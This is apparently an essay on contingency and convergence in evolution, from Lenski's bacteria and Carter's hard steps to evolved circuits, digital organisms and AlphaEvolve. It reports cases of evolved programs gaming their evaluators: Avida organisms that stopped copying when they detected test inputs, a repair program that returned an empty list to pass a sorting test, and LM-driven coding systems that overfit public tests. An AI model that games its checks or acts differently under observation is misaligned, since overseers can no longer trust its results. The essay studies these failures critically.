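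The three-gene NK landscape with K = 1 shows both ideas. A lineage at 001 has a fitness of 0.33, and any of its three possible mutations would raise it. If the third gene mutates first, the lineage reaches 000, a peak with a fitness of 0.60, and stays there. If the second gene mutates first, it reaches 011, from which the only uphill step leads to the higher peak at 111. The outcome is unpredictable because it depends on which mutation comes first. It also depends on the starting point, since a lineage that starts at 000 stays there, while one that starts at 011 always ends at 111. With K = 0, every lineage would reach the same peak, like the marble. As *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* explains, later changes don't depend on earlier ones if mutations don't affect each other's benefits.

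Gould sometimes described the replay as starting from an identical past and sometimes from a slightly altered one. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, think he mostly meant the altered version. Beatty disagrees in a later blog post, also called *Replaying Life's Tape*. A replay that began by removing *Pikaia* could show that vertebrates depended on its survival, but not whether that survival was luck. To find that out, one would have to start before the extinctions, with all the animals in place, and see how often *Pikaia* survived.

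### Conway Morris and the case from convergence

The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris had described many of the Burgess animals. In 1985 he suggested, much as Gould did, that if the clock were turned back, the successful groups might include relatives of *Wiwaxia* instead of molluscs. Gould quoted the remark in his book.

Conway Morris later became Gould's best-known opponent. In *The Crucible of Creation* (1998), he argued that many of the strangest Burgess animals were early relatives of living groups, so the Cambrian had fewer entirely separate body plans than Gould supposed. For example, Conway Morris had originally reconstructed *Hallucigenia* as walking on stiff spines, but other researchers turned it the other way up and linked it to the velvet worms. Such relationships do not settle whether the survivors were lucky, because an animal with living relatives can still die out by chance.

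His stronger argument is that it matters less than Gould thought which animals survived, because the descendants of any survivors would have faced similar problems and found similar solutions. He writes that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited". Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, extends the argument to microbes. Bacteria and archaea, two ancient groups of single-celled organisms, independently evolved rotating motors that drive their whip-like tails. Both groups also include species adapted to very hot or very salty water, so he thinks microbes on other planets may be more predictable than we would expect.

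The two positions are partly compatible. A replay could fail to produce *Homo sapiens* and still produce some other animal that made tools and talked. They conflict over Gould's sentence about "anything like" our species, which depends on how similar an animal must be to count as like us.

### Twelve populations of bacteria

When Gould regretted that nobody could perform his experiment, a small version of it had already started. In 1988 the American biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestral strain and began growing them in identical flasks with a little glucose. Each day his team moves a hundredth of each population to fresh medium, where it takes between six and seven generations to grow back. Every 500 generations they freeze samples, which they can later thaw and grow again.

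The twelve populations evolved in similar ways for more than 65,000 generations. All became much fitter in the flasks, grew faster and had larger cells. Many of the beneficial mutations were in the same genes, though rarely at the same DNA letter. But half the populations evolved much higher mutation rates, and the twelve differ considerably in how well they grow on other foods.

A much larger difference involved citrate, a potential food in the medium that *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to use it. According to National Geographic's *A New Step In Evolution*, citrate users made up 0.5 per cent of that population at generation 31,500 and 19 per cent about a thousand generations later. The other eleven populations still lacked the ability after 30 years. The bacteria already had a gene for a protein that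 brings citrate into the cell, but the gene was switched off in oxygen. A duplication placed a copy of the gene next to a DNA sequence that switched the copy on.

Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, considered two explanations. The final mutation might be so rare that any population could have been the first to get it, or earlier mutations in this population might have made the change more likely. To decide between them, Blount thawed bacteria from different points in the population's past and let them evolve again, thousands of times in all.

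He found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among nine trillion cells descended from 60 samples of the first 15,000 generations. The result for the ancestor means that its rate of evolving the ability was very probably below one in 2.8 trillion cells, though not necessarily zero. The ability evolved again only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later, and rarely even then, so something in the population's history had made it more likely to evolve.

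Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) found in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that competition also mattered. A crude ability to use citrate would have been slightly useful to the original ancestor, but mutants that were much better at using glucose were spreading then, and any rare citrate user would have lost out to them. Some of the mutations that improved growth on glucose then made citrate use harmful. Later mutations made it slightly useful again, and by then competition had eased and citrate users could survive long enough to improve.

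Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, object to the usual reading of the experiment. They and a colleague had earlier selected *E. coli* directly and intensely for citrate use and obtained new citrate users with equivalent mutations. The ability is therefore much easier to evolve under strong direct selection than it appeared to be in Lenski's experiment. This is a good reason not to call the change a near miracle, but it does not undo Blount's result that, under Lenski's conditions, bacteria with different histories had different chances of evolving citrate use.

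Another replay from Lenski's collection gave a repeatable outcome that nobody could have predicted from fitness alone. Two lineages competed within one population, and the one that eventually died out was fitter at first. When researchers restarted the competition from early samples, the initially less fit lineage tended to win again, because it was more likely to produce mutations with large benefits. Two of its genes interacted in a way that left more room for improvement.

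### How far replays agree

In their 2018 review, Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 laboratory studies of 17 species. Populations with the same ancestor and the same conditions usually changed in similar directions. They were most alike in fitness, less alike in bodily traits, and least alike in their exact mutations. One exception was a set of five algae populations grown with extra carbon dioxide, which showed two starkly different responses.

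Some of the experiments started with populations that had already diverged. In one, researchers took bacteria from each of Lenski's twelve populations after 2,000 generations on glucose and moved them to another sugar, maltose. The populations differed widely at first in how well they grew on maltose, but after a thousand generations their fitness was nearly the same. Selection erased less of the difference between populations that had been apart for longer or had come from more distinct environments.

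*Anolis* lizards in the Caribbean provide a natural version of the same test. Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico each have their own species, but similar types live on all four. Those on narrow twigs have short legs and creep slowly, while those on trunks and the ground have longer legs and run after prey. All of these lizards are close relatives, which may be why they evolved such similar forms.

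More distant relatives often solve the same problem differently. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, both extract grubs from wood. The woodpecker hammers with its beak and pulls out the grub with its long tongue, while the aye-aye gnaws with chisel-like teeth and pulls out the grub with a thin, flexible finger. Whether this counts as convergence depends on whether one compares what the animals do or the body parts they use to do it.

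It is also hard to estimate from examples how often convergence happens. Mammals evolved sabre teeth at least five times, but nobody knows how many other lineages faced the same conditions and did not evolve them. Blount and colleagues point out that a list of animals with no close parallel, such as elephants, chameleons and the platypus, could be as long as the list of convergent ones. In New Zealand, where bats were the only native land mammals, no animals evolved to look like the missing mammals. The islands instead had giant flightless birds, flightless parrots and a bat that forages on the ground.

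### Independent solutions and inherited tools

Convergence counts against Gould only to the extent that the lineages evolved their solutions independently, which is difficult to judge. Biologists think image-forming eyes, for example, may have evolved about 40 times. Yet the eyes of people, octopuses and flies all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same control genes, such as PAX6, which their common ancestor already had. The optics of these eyes evolved independently, but from some of the same inherited proteins and genes.

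The philosopher Russell Powell makes this distinction central to *Contingency and Convergence* (2020). If related animals repeat a solution because they inherited the same way of developing, the repetition may be the result of one early accident, so Gould could accept any number of such cases. Lineages that reached the same function through different internal mechanisms are stronger evidence against Gould's view. Powell thinks the evolution of complex brains in vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods (octopuses, squids and their relatives) is evidence of this kind, but he is much more doubtful that human-style technological culture would evolve again.

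His test has to be applied to particular features rather than to whole animals, because any two animals share some inheritance. Octopuses and people, for example, inherited nerve cells from a common ancestor, but not large brains.

### Apes, crows and octopuses

Several groups of animals have evolved impressive abilities to learn and solve problems. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) collects examples and gives approximate dates for the ancestors these animals shared with us.

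| Animals | Last common ancestor with humans | Examples of ability |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | about 6 million years ago | making and using tools |
| Elephants | about 100 million years ago | tool use, a sense of number, recognising themselves in a mirror |
| Crows and ravens | about 300 million years ago | making tools, hiding food and deceiving thieves |
| Octopuses | at least 560 million years ago | memory, tool use, visual signals |

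Chimpanzees are weak evidence that intelligence evolves convergently, because both our species may have inherited much of it from a shared ape ancestor. Crows are much better evidence. A captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook without training and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Octopuses are better still, since the ancestor they share with us was a tiny worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system.

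Bird brains also look quite different from ours. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* (2025) reports that crows and parrots perform about as well as chimpanzees, though their brains weigh at most 25 grams and a chimpanzee's weighs about 400. Mammals do much of their complex thinking with the cortex, a layered sheet of cells. In birds, the corresponding part of the forebrain, the pallium, is mostly arranged in clusters. Yet birds and mammals separately evolved a region for planning and control that is richly supplied with the signalling chemical dopamine, and similar brain activity for holding information in memory. Both also have many neurons that combine information from different sources. These features may be hard to replace in any vertebrate brain that does the same work.

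The contrast between clusters and layers is not complete. *Conscious birds* (2025) describes layers and columns in the sensory parts of the bird pallium, with repeated circuits like those in the mammalian cortex. Birds and mammals could have inherited these circuits from their common ancestor or evolved them separately. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña and colleagues (2025) compared developing chicks, geckos and mice and found that the neurons in corresponding circuits arise at different times and in different regions of the embryo, which suggests that the circuits evolved separately in birds and mammals.

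But the basic regions of the pallium are older than the split between birds and mammals, and *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* (2026) notes that biologists still disagree about how many there are and which ones correspond across species. The circuits could therefore be new while the regions that contain them are inherited. The octopus avoids most of this problem because its last common ancestor with vertebrates had no pallium.

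### Why our own existence is weak evidence

Shulman and Bostrom explain why we cannot safely conclude that intelligence is not very hard to evolve just because it evolved on Earth. Some writers on artificial intelligence have drawn this conclusion and used it to suggest that engineers should be able to produce intelligence too. But whether intelligent life evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, everyone who wonders about the question will live on a planet where it evolved. This is an observation selection effect, in which observers can only see the cases that produced observers.

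People disagree about how much to conclude from this. Shulman and Bostrom use a story about a fair coin to show why. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know all this and find yourself in one of the first ten rooms.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of the observers who exist. You would certainly be in the first ten rooms after heads, but would have only a 1 per cent chance of being there after tails. Learning that you are in one of those rooms therefore makes heads 100 times as likely as tails. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence favours hypotheses with more observers. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you learn your room number, so the two effects cancel and heads and tails end up equally likely.

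The Self-Indication Assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be more observers like us. If the alternative is that intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, almost no biological evidence could outweigh that argument. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion about biology without examining any biological evidence. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, our existence alone does not favour either view, so biological evidence still matters.

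The selection effect does not apply to some of that evidence. Observers must find that every step necessary for their own evolution happened at least once, but they need not find that it happened twice or in other lineages. Echolocation, for example, was not part of our ancestry. If we initially thought it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1 per cent or on all of the planets with observers, finding it on Earth would make the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first.

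Crows and octopuses are useful for the same reason. Our existence did not require either of them to become clever. Shulman's slides on the subject leave three possibilities:

- Human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily once animals have nervous systems.
- The level that crows and octopuses reached is easy, but getting from there to human intelligence is very hard.
- The worm-like ancestor had an unusually good kind of nervous system, and all its clever descendants benefited from the same stroke of luck.

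We cannot decide between these by looking at convergence among living animals. It isn't evidence of how hard it was for life, complex cells or the first neurons to appear, because every animal on the list inherited them. It also cannot rule out a difficult last step, since only one lineage has built telescopes. Shulman and Bostrom add that the lack of a second such lineage may not show much, because the first species to reach that stage may prevent others from following. People have driven many animals extinct and now occupy the niche that another toolmaking species might have filled.

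### Carter's hard steps

The timing of our evolution is another kind of evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter observed that intelligence took a few billion years to appear on Earth, which is close to the total time the planet can support life. He saw no reason for the typical time needed to evolve intelligence to be close to the lifetime of a star. If it were much shorter, we would probably have appeared much earlier. Carter concluded that it is much longer, so most planets become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves, and we live on one of the exceptions.

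His model explains our late arrival by a few hard steps, each of which would typically take longer than the time available. Suppose that a hard step takes an average of τ years, much longer than the time t available. The chance that it happens by then is about t/τ. If n such steps have to happen in order, the chance that all of them happen by then is proportional to tⁿ. Among the planets that succeed before their habitable period T ends, the fraction that had already succeeded by time t is

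(t/T)ⁿ.

The formula no longer depends on how difficult the steps are. A step that normally takes 20 billion years and one that normally takes 20 trillion will typically have taken about the same time on a planet where both succeeded. The economist Robin Hanson compared this to hearing only from burglars who picked a series of locks within an hour. The very difficult locks would all have taken about the same time on average, even if one normally takes a million years.

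The number of hard steps does, however, affect the timing. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may remain habitable for another 1.1 billion. With one hard step, about 80 per cent of successful planets would have succeeded by our stage. With seven, Hanson puts the share at 21 per cent, and with a hundred it would be about three in ten billion. The model therefore allows a few extremely unlikely events but not a long series of them. It also implies that there was probably no more than one hard step in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

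Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, question whether any steps were hard in this sense. The most popular candidates are the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and human beings. Each seems to have happened only once, which makes it look improbable. Mills and colleagues give other reasons why we might see a single origin:

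- Other lineages may have made the same step and died out without leaving recognisable fossils. The ancestors of plants and algae took in bacteria that became the parts of their cells that capture sunlight. For a long time biologists thought this had happened only once, but an amoeba called *Paulinella* did something similar between 90 and 140 million years ago. Only three such species are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably have no idea that they existed.
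- The first lineage to succeed may have taken the available food or space and prevented later attempts.
- The step may have destroyed the conditions that made it possible. Life began without oxygen in the air, for example, and photosynthesis later filled the air with it.

They offer another explanation for our late arrival. Animals need oxygen, and the Earth took billions of years to build up enough of it. If complex life evolved soon after each new environment became available, our timing reflects how slowly the planet changed rather than a run of luck. Carter assumes that nothing of this kind held evolution back.

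This is a serious alternative, but Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted Carter. The oxygen came from photosynthesis, so if photosynthesis was improbable, a slow rise in oxygen only moves the unlikely event to an earlier date. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (2025) defends Carter's model partly because it would explain why we see no sign of other civilisations. That is weak support, since astronomers have searched very little of the sky. Evidence from old rocks or another planet that one of the proposed steps had a second origin would be more informative.

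### Abilities, motives and architecture

The evidence from convergence is strongest for abilities. Memory, flexible learning and tool use appeared in animals whose common ancestors probably had little of any of them. Each helps an animal deal with a changing world, so selection could favour it in many different bodies, as Dennett would expect of a Good Trick.

Convergence is weaker evidence for how a mind must work internally. Crows manage without the layered cortex that mammals use, and an octopus has most of its neurons in its arms. Shulman and Bostrom warn that similar behaviour can hide such differences. A chess program can beat every human player using methods that may be no help with anything else. Likewise, the methods behind a crow's toolmaking might or might not extend to science.

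Convergence shows even less about motives. Crows live in families, can learn from one another, and deceive birds that might steal their food. Most octopuses live alone, and a mother usually dies at about the time her eggs hatch. Both can solve puzzles, but this ability doesn't seem to have made octopuses social in the way crows are. The experiments would not easily reveal deeper differences in what the animals want, because researchers usually reward them with food. Hunger motivates all of them, but they all descend from animals that had to eat, so this similarity need not be a result of convergence.

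## Evolved circuits and digital organisms

Crows, octopuses and people all inherited the same cell chemistry and many of the same genes. Circuits and computer programs did not descend from living things, so breeding them shows what selection produces from a different starting point. People often cite these experiments as evidence that blind search finds designs no engineer would conceive. The search is blind only in the sense that mutations occur whether or not they help, and in most of the experiments a person decides what counts as a good result.

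The claim can mean at least three things:

- Engineers search only a narrow region of the designs that would work.
- Evolution works under other constraints and so searches a different region.
- Strange designs that work fill most of the space.

The last of these is much stronger than the others, because a search can find a strange design even if such designs are extremely rare.

### Thompson's tone circuit

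Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex carried out the best-known experiment, which he described in 1996 in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits a computer can rewrite. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the chip's 64-by-64 grid of cells. Each cell applies a simple logical rule to signals from its four neighbours and can also pass signals straight through. A string of 1,800 zeros and ones sets up the hundred cells, so there are 2¹⁸⁰⁰, or about 10⁵⁴², possible configurations.

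The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000. Ideally, its output would stay at five volts for one tone and at zero for the other. This is easy with a clock, but Thompson provided neither a clock nor any parts outside the chip. A cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while a cycle of either tone lasts at least tens of thousands of times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

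Thompson began with fifty random strings. He loaded each one onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the circuit by how much its average output differed between the two tones. The best circuit passed unchanged into the next generation, and offspring of the higher-scoring circuits filled the other 49 places. Most offspring combined two parents' strings, and they had 2.7 mutations on average. He ran 5,000 generations, or 250,000 tests of about five seconds each, which took two to three weeks.

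None of the first fifty circuits could do any part of the task, and the best held its output at five volts. After 220 generations, the best circuit did little more than copy its input. Later circuits gained a clean response to one tone, lost it, and eventually swapped which tone produced the high voltage. The last visible errors disappeared around generation 4,100.

The scoring rule was essential. Thompson's earlier experiments, which checked only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates a logical 1 from a logical 0, had failed. Measuring the average voltage gave credit for very slight differences in output between the tones, so selection could favor slightly better circuits long before any circuit could do the job.

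To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed cells at constant values and kept each change that did no harm. By his count, the working circuit used only 32 cells. Some of these had no chain of connections to the output, yet fixing one of them disrupted the circuit badly. Thompson suspected that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields. Later tests showed that they lie on or next to the path of important signals and probably alter the delays slightly. The main timing mechanism remains unexplained. It may depend on stray electric charge, and neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced it.

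The circuit was less fragile than popular accounts often suggest. It worked perfectly over the range of about ten degrees Celsius to which the chip had been exposed during the experiment. At 43 °C its output flickered for one tone, and at 23.5 °C it flickered for the other. When Thompson moved the final population to a different part of the same chip, the previous best circuit's score fell by about 7 per cent, but another circuit in the population scored within 0.1 per cent of perfect. A hundred more generations restored perfect performance. The circuit also worked less well on a second chip of the same model.

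Thompson explained the strange design by pointing out that engineers must be able to calculate what a circuit will do, so they divide it into parts, limit how the parts affect each other, and usually use a clock to keep them in step. His search only measured results, so it could use interactions that no designer could have calculated. This is good evidence that engineers avoid many workable circuits, but weaker evidence that no engineer could have solved the same puzzle, because Thompson did not test his search against engineers. He thought his circuit used much less silicon than a human design would need, but admitted that "genius designers" might prove him wrong.

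Other groups have checked parts of this result. The manufacturer discontinued Thompson's chip, and later models had secret configuration formats, so Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, used a newer chip whose format outsiders had worked out. They evolved circuits for two simpler tasks, making the output voltage swing widely and producing pulses at a set rate. They also loaded one hand-made oscillator onto four chips of the same model, and its speed ranged from 9.4 to 9.9 million cycles a second. Supposedly identical chips thus differ in ways that could affect an evolved circuit. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) reports circuits that were sensitive to temperature and to the particular piece of silicon. In *Evolution in Materio*, researchers evolved a tone discriminator in a different material, though some attempts failed.

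### An accidental radio and a NASA antenna

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a circuit that used something its maker had not meant to provide. Paul Layzell had built a board on which programmable switches connected ten transistors. He wanted an oscillator that produced 25,000 cycles a second without a capacitor, the part that normally sets the timing. A random network of transistors is very unlikely to oscillate, so he also rewarded any strong output signal, even noise, to get the search started.

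Ten of his twenty runs produced an oscillator within 1 per cent of the target. But some circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They amplified radio signals from nearby computers, using the board's copper tracks as an aerial. This worked because the scoring gave partial credit, which had been needed to make the task feasible.

Other circuits depended on their surroundings in different ways. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, a circuit worked only while the oscilloscope measuring it was connected.

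Engineers had been building radio receivers for about a century, but the accidental radio came about in a new way. Bird and Layzell argue that nothing similar could happen in a simulation, because a simulated circuit can respond only to influences that the programmer has included. A search on real hardware therefore covers possibilities that an engineer's model leaves out, even if the engineer would recognise the result immediately.

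NASA's evolved antenna shows that such methods can also meet ordinary engineering requirements. It flew in 2006 on the three small satellites of the Space Technology 5 mission, and looks like a bent paper clip. A computer evolved the shapes in simulation, and engineers built and measured antennas before launch. When the planned orbit changed, the team altered the fitness function and evolved a new design. The antenna had to work in space, so it could not depend on accidents of the place where it evolved, as the radio did. Its success is a stronger practical result than either Thompson's or Layzell's. But the engineers had already decided that the antenna would be a bent wire, so the search was wide only among bent-wire designs.

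### Parasites in computer memory

In 1990 the American ecologist Thomas Ray started a digital world called Tierra that has no fitness function. Its organisms are short programs that copy themselves in a computer's memory, with occasional errors. They compete for memory and processor time, and when the memory fills, the system deletes mostly the older programs. Ray wrote the first organism himself, a program of 80 instructions.

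Before long, organisms of only 45 instructions appeared. They were parasites that had lost the instructions for copying and used those of neighbouring programs instead. Being short was an advantage because shorter programs take less time to copy. Hosts that resisted the parasites evolved next, and then programs that exploited the parasites by taking over their processor time.

A 45-instruction parasite cannot reproduce alone, so it is viable only in the right surroundings, just as a tiger needs oxygen and prey. Parasitism was possible only because Ray let programs run each other's instructions, though he did not write a parasite himself.

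Biologists already knew about parasites, so Tierra is better evidence that evolution can find a known strategy in a new medium than that it produces designs nobody would think of. If parasitism helps an organism reproduce wherever organisms can use each other's machinery, it is what Dennett calls a Good Trick.

### Avida and the value of simpler steps

In 2003 Richard Lenski, who started the long bacterial experiment, published an experiment on digital organisms with Charles Ofria and other colleagues. They used Avida, a system that developed from the same idea as Tierra. Organisms in Avida copy themselves and can gain extra processor time by performing logic functions on binary numbers.

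The hardest of the nine functions, called EQU, compares two binary numbers and gives a 1 wherever their digits agree. For 1100 and 1010, the answer is 1001. Avida's only built-in logic instruction is NAND, which gives a 0 where both digits are 1 and a 1 everywhere else. An organism needs at least five NAND operations to perform EQU, plus instructions that move the numbers into place.

Lenski and his colleagues ran fifty populations in which all nine functions earned a reward, with larger rewards for harder ones. EQU evolved in 23 of them. They ran another fifty in which only EQU earned a reward, and it evolved in none. If each of these populations had also had a 46 per cent chance of evolving EQU, the probability of all fifty failing would have been about 4 in 10¹⁴. Fifty failures are still compatible with a success rate of a few per cent, so the second result does not show that EQU was impossible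 without rewards for simpler functions.

The same programs were possible in both sets of populations, including those that perform EQU, and only the rewards differed. A biologist who had seen only the second set might have concluded that EQU was an unworkable design, when the problem was that selection had no path to it.

Lineages could reach EQU by different paths, and no single simpler function was indispensable. The first organisms to perform EQU differed from their parents by only one or two mutations but from the original ancestor by many, and EQU depended on a large number of those earlier changes. Some mutations on the way to EQU were harmful when they appeared, but a later mutation made use of them before the lineage died out. This is a small-scale answer to Wright's problem of how a lineage can leave a peak, because it shows that a lineage can survive a short loss of fitness.

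Avida has the same weakness as Dawkins's weasel program, though to a lesser degree. Lenski and his colleagues made the intermediates useful by rewarding them, so the experiment cannot show how often intermediates are useful in nature. It does show that rewarding simple functions can lead to a complex one even if nobody specifies the order of the steps. The software is public, so other researchers can rerun the experiment with different rewards.

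### Surprising results and how often they occur

In a separate study of high mutation rates, Ofria tried to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. The computer moved every new mutant to a test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates still rose, because the test always used the same inputs and organisms had evolved that stopped copying when they received them. After Ofria varied the inputs, organisms evolved that performed the functions that sped up their copying only some of the time, which often let them pass the test by chance.

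This story comes from Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They asked researchers for anecdotes, received 90 submissions and published 32. Many concern fitness functions that rewarded the wrong thing:

- Karl Sims bred simulated creatures for speed over ten seconds. Some grew tall and rigid and simply fell over, which gave them a high average speed.
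- A program that evolved repairs for faulty software had to fix one that sorted numbers. It produced a version that always returned an empty list, which the test accepted because an empty list contains nothing out of order.
- A search for low-energy arrangements of carbon put all the atoms at the same point, because the physicists' model did not forbid it.

These surprising results are not workable designs, because the carbon arrangement cannot exist and the sorting program does not sort. They show how a fitness function can differ from what its author wanted.

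Other anecdotes describe designs that work. Researchers searched for a way to make a simulated six-legged robot walk without its feet touching the ground. They expected to find none, but the search produced a robot that turned over and walked on its elbows. Some results are ordinary. One system evolved the classic four-legged table, and another produced creatures that crawled like inchworms, with opposing muscles like those of real animals.

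A collection like this cannot show how often such surprises occur. Thirty-two surprises could come from a hundred experiments or a hundred thousand, and nobody counted the searches that failed or gave the expected answer. Lehman and colleagues chose the stories for being surprising, and the people who submitted them became co-authors, so publication was not an independent check. Retelling can also make a story more striking. For example, Lehman and colleagues write that Thompson's circuit worked only at the specific temperatures of the laboratory, but they don't mention that it tolerated a range of about ten degrees.

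In one case, we do have some idea how common a strange design is. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small two-wheeled robots that had to drive towards a light. In the textbook design, each of two light sensors controls the wheel on the opposite side, and the robot steers towards the light in a series of slight turns. Many of the evolved robots instead approached it in spinning loops. When Watson and Ficici analysed the possible settings, they found that a very large part of the genetic space produced spinning, and only a tiny part produced the textbook design, which needs a delicate balance. Spinning also worked better at high speeds and coped better with differences between robots.

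The search therefore found spinning partly because it was common, much as simple biomorphs appear often because many genotypes produce them. This supports the claim that strange designs can outnumber conventional ones, at least for a robot with two sensors and two wheels. We cannot infer from this whether the same is true of animals or of circuits with a hundred cells.

### Search with learned guidance

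Machine learning has since made it possible to search large spaces without physically testing every candidate. In 2024, Kaushik Sengupta of Princeton University and colleagues published layouts for radio chips designed this way. Engineers usually assemble such layouts from familiar shapes, such as coils. Sengupta's team trained a neural network to predict how almost any pattern of small metal squares would handle radio signals, and a search program used its predictions to choose patterns. The resulting layouts look like random blotches. The team made some of the chips and measured them. Like designed proteins with no natural relatives, they are evidence that workable designs exist outside the usual families, though not that most blotches work. Sengupta has said that human designers still have to correct the program's mistakes.

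*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025 as a system for evolving computer programs. It keeps a population of programs, and a language model rewrites some of the better ones to make new ones. An evaluator, usually supplied by the user, then scores the new programs.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 tables of numbers. The ordinary method takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers, and one based on Volker Strassen's work of 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve's method takes 48 and works for complex numbers, which include the square root of −1. Anyone can check it by working through the algebra, without trusting Google. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that, in its developers' own tests, matched or exceeded AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.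 This suggests that such results do not require Google's system.

This search is much less blind than Thompson's. A language model learns from programs people have written, so its changes tend to resemble those a programmer might try. People also do much of the preparation. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a programmer supplies instructions, a starting program and the evaluator. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

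Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined the search itself by recording 121 runs of four similar systems, each run lasting 100 rounds. The runs covered five language models and 16 problems in mathematics and programming. They classified every change to a program and found that the most common kind was tuning, which alters numerical settings. Larger structural changes were less common but more likely to raise the score.

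They then took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and used a standard method to tune only their numerical settings, with 24 tests per program. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program did at least as well as the best program from the whole run. In one geometry problem, the run reached a score of 0.521 after 100 rounds, while tuning one of its earlier programs gave 0.886. Late improvements on these problems were therefore often just better settings for a structure the search had already found.

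In a typical run, about 30 per cent of the lines of code that the model added were identical to lines that the same lineage had deleted earlier. The final program was usually only about four to six changes from the starting program, although one change could rewrite a lot of code. When Pelleriti and colleagues gave a model the same prompt that had led to a breakthrough, it almost never wrote the same program again, and the new programs typically earned about three-quarters of the original score.

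A high score did not always mean a better design. Some programming contests have a private set of tests as well as a public one. Pelleriti and colleagues ran the private tests on 30 results and found that two of the four systems had often fitted their programs too closely to the public tests. On one problem, one system gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while another lost 1,610 even though its public score had improved.

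These runs show that a record score is not enough to establish that a search has reached an unfamiliar region. Someone has to compare the program with earlier ones. Because the runs were short and used open systems, they do not show that AlphaEvolve's mathematical results are mere tuning.

### What counts as a working design

Whether engineers seem to search too narrowly depends partly on what they need from a design. A manufacturer needs a circuit that works on every chip of a given model, on hot and cold days, and whatever is plugged in nearby. Thompson's circuit performed worse on another chip and outside its temperature range, and some of Layzell's oscillators depended on a soldering iron. Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures, which would favour circuits that did not rely on one chip's peculiarities. This requirement would rule out many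 of the oddest circuits. Some of the region that engineers ignore therefore contains many designs they have good reason to reject, but the antenna and the radio chips show that other parts of it are useful. These successes do not make blind search better in general, because the No Free Lunch theorems show that no search method is best for all possible problems.

We also cannot tell from the experiments what share of the space works. Thompson tested 250,000 circuits, but they were not independent samples. His population had become genetically similar before its scores began to rise, so most of the circuits were close relatives. A long search in one part of the space can produce a very unusual circuit without revealing anything about the rest.

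The random samples in these studies are small, but few of the circuits in them showed any ability at their task. None of Thompson's first fifty circuits could do the task at all. Whitley and colleagues generally had to try a few dozen random circuits to find one that scored above zero, however low the score, even though their tasks were simpler.

Workable circuits, like Dennett's viable genomes, could be a Vanishing fraction of the space and still be Vast in number. If only one in 10¹⁰⁰ of Thompson's 10⁵⁴² configurations could tell the tones apart, 10⁴⁴² would work, and nearly all of them might look strange. But someone picking configurations at random would almost certainly never find one that worked.

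## From evolved organisms to evolved minds

Thompson's circuit showed that a search can find a working device that no engineer would have designed. Writers on artificial intelligence similarly claim that evolution has produced only a small cluster of possible minds, and that engineers may produce very different ones. The best-known version of this claim is by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of artificial intelligence.

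### Yudkowsky's map of minds

In his 2008 post *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, Yudkowsky says that asking what artificial intelligences will be like is a trick question, because it assumes that AIs form a natural class, as human beings do. He notes that animals, plants and bacteria share essentially the same ATP synthase, a rotating molecular machine that makes the ATP cells run on. The enzyme has hardly changed in two billion years because so many other genes depend on it that a mutation in it will tend to break something. He suggests that two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia, which share this enzyme.

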